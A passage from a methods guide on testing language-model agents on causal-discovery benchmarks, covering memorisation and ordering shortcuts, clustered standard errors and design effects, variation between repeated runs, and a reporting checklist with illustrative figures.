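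A tester can also check for memorisation by prompting the model directly. *DMCD* (2026) has the model complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper and identify the paper from the variable descriptions. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) prompts models for the variable names, and bases its main conclusions only on the five benchmarks that the models recalled poorly. Such tests can reveal memorisation but can't rule it out, because a model may have learned the arrows without being able to recite the names.

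Clues from the order of the variables are easier to overlook. Every arrow in the bus graph A → B → D ← C runs forward in the alphabet, so an agent that directs PC's undirected line between A and B alphabetically gets the true graph. Programs that generate graphs often create causes before effects and number the variables as they go, so the numbers reveal the direction of every arrow. Deb and colleagues shuffle the numbers for this reason. The order of the answer options can matter too. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, ask about each direction five times with the options in each order, and keep an answer only if it wins the majority with both orders.

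To test for the effects of names and order together, the tester can make a second version of each item with meaningless names and with the variables, columns and statements in a new order. After translating the answers back to the original names, the tester counts how many answer labels changed. As with edited tool outputs, the tester also needs a plain rerun of the original items for comparison. If 12% of answer labels change in the second version and 4% change in the plain rerun, names and order probably affect the answers.

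The best protection against memorised items is to generate new ones after the model's training has ended. *CausalDS* can produce a new exam whenever a tester needs one. It also reports that results were stable when the stories and variable names were replaced and everything else was kept the same. Generated graphs need enough variables to be new, because there are only 31 different causal graphs with four variables if names are ignored, compared with 5,984 with six.

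### Counting graphs instead of statements

The usual standard error for a share p of correct answers out of n is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 80% of 600 answers are correct, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. But the formula assumes that the answers are independent, and answers to six statements about the same graph are not, because errors tend to cluster, as with S1 and S4.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

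1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of statements per graph, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same graph. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the agent always gets a graph's statements all right or all wrong. With six statements per graph and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so the 600 statements carry as much information as about 171 independent ones (600/3.5). The standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.1 points, and the 95% interval widens from 77–83% to 74–86%.

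Adding more statements about the same graphs makes the score only slightly more precise. Twelve statements on each of the 100 graphs give about as much information as 185 independent statements. Spreading the same 1,200 statements over 200 graphs, six on each, gives about as much as 343.

The tester doesn't need to know ρ to calculate the standard error from finished results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered* standard errors, which for this test are

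SE = (1/n) × √(sum over graphs of (sum over the graph's statements of (s − s̄))²)

where s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s̄ is the overall accuracy. If a graph's errors cluster, its inner sum is far from zero and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, so the result here would read "600 statements, 100 graphs". *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does these calculations.

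Clustered standard errors are unreliable when a test has few graphs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems from a larger pool. When each problem came from a different template, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%, still below the intended 95%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Estimating ρ from separate pilot data and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect worked better. A tester with only ten graphs can do the same, using results from an earlier test as the pilot data.

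The usual confidence intervals are less reliable on small tests, even when the questions aren't grouped. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 independent questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If an agent gets all of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%.

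Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered confidence intervals were too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate there. For F1, they recommend a Bayesian method over resampling. That method treats the items as independent, so a tester with several statements per graph would have to adapt it.

When two agents answer the same questions, the tester should calculate the difference between their scores on each graph and then the standard error of those differences. Both agents tend to score lower on the same graphs, and taking differences cancels out this shared variation. In Miller's example, two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. By his formula, the paired comparison halves the variance, although he writes that it reduces it by a third. Detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time then takes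 about 730 independent questions, not the 969 he calculates. Most causal tests have far fewer questions than either number.

### Running the same test again

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each attempted the same 54 ACED-REPAIR worlds three times. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rates were 43%, 22% and 31%, and GPT-6 Astra's were 41%, 48% and 39%. GPT-6.1 Sol was two points ahead after the first run, but GPT-6 Astra's average over all three runs was 11 points higher.

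The fall from 43% to 22% is larger than chance would normally produce between two runs of an unchanged system (p = 0.003). It may still be a fluke, but the hosted model may also have changed. Testers can guard against such changes by recording the model version and date of every run, and by alternating between the agents they compare instead of testing one after the other.

If the agent is run three times on 600 statements, the tester should average each statement's results over the runs before calculating the clustered standard error, because the 1,800 results aren't independent. Extra runs reduce only the error that comes from the agent's own variability. In another of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes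 from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

An average over runs doesn't show how far a user can rely on a single answer. On the realistic exam in *CausalDS*, Kimi K2.6 had an average pass rate of 76.8%. On the fixed set of tasks, it passed 91.2% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 61.8% all three times. GPT-6 Astra passed 100% at least once and 94.1% all three times.

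### A reporting checklist

The numbers in the right-hand column are invented, for the test with 600 statements on 100 graphs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer key | Data key for unlimited observational data; the instructions define "uncertain" |
| Label shares | 45% false, 30% true, 25% uncertain |
| Baselines | Always "false" 45%; agent without data 44%; PC's graph read by a program 78% |
| Correctness | 80% of statements |
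| Grounding | 84% of statements: 72% right and grounded, 12% wrong but grounded; another 8% right but not grounded |
| Call and tool failures | Wrong arguments in 3% of calls; error or unusable output in 2%; no valid answer for 1% of statements, counted as wrong |
| Judge validation | A language model turned free text into labels and agreed with a person on 188 of 200 (kappa 0.91) |
| Shortcut test | 5% of labels changed after shuffling names and order, 4% in a plain rerun |
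| Runs | 79%, 82% and 79%, with model version and dates |
| Interval for correctness | 74–86%, clustered by graph |
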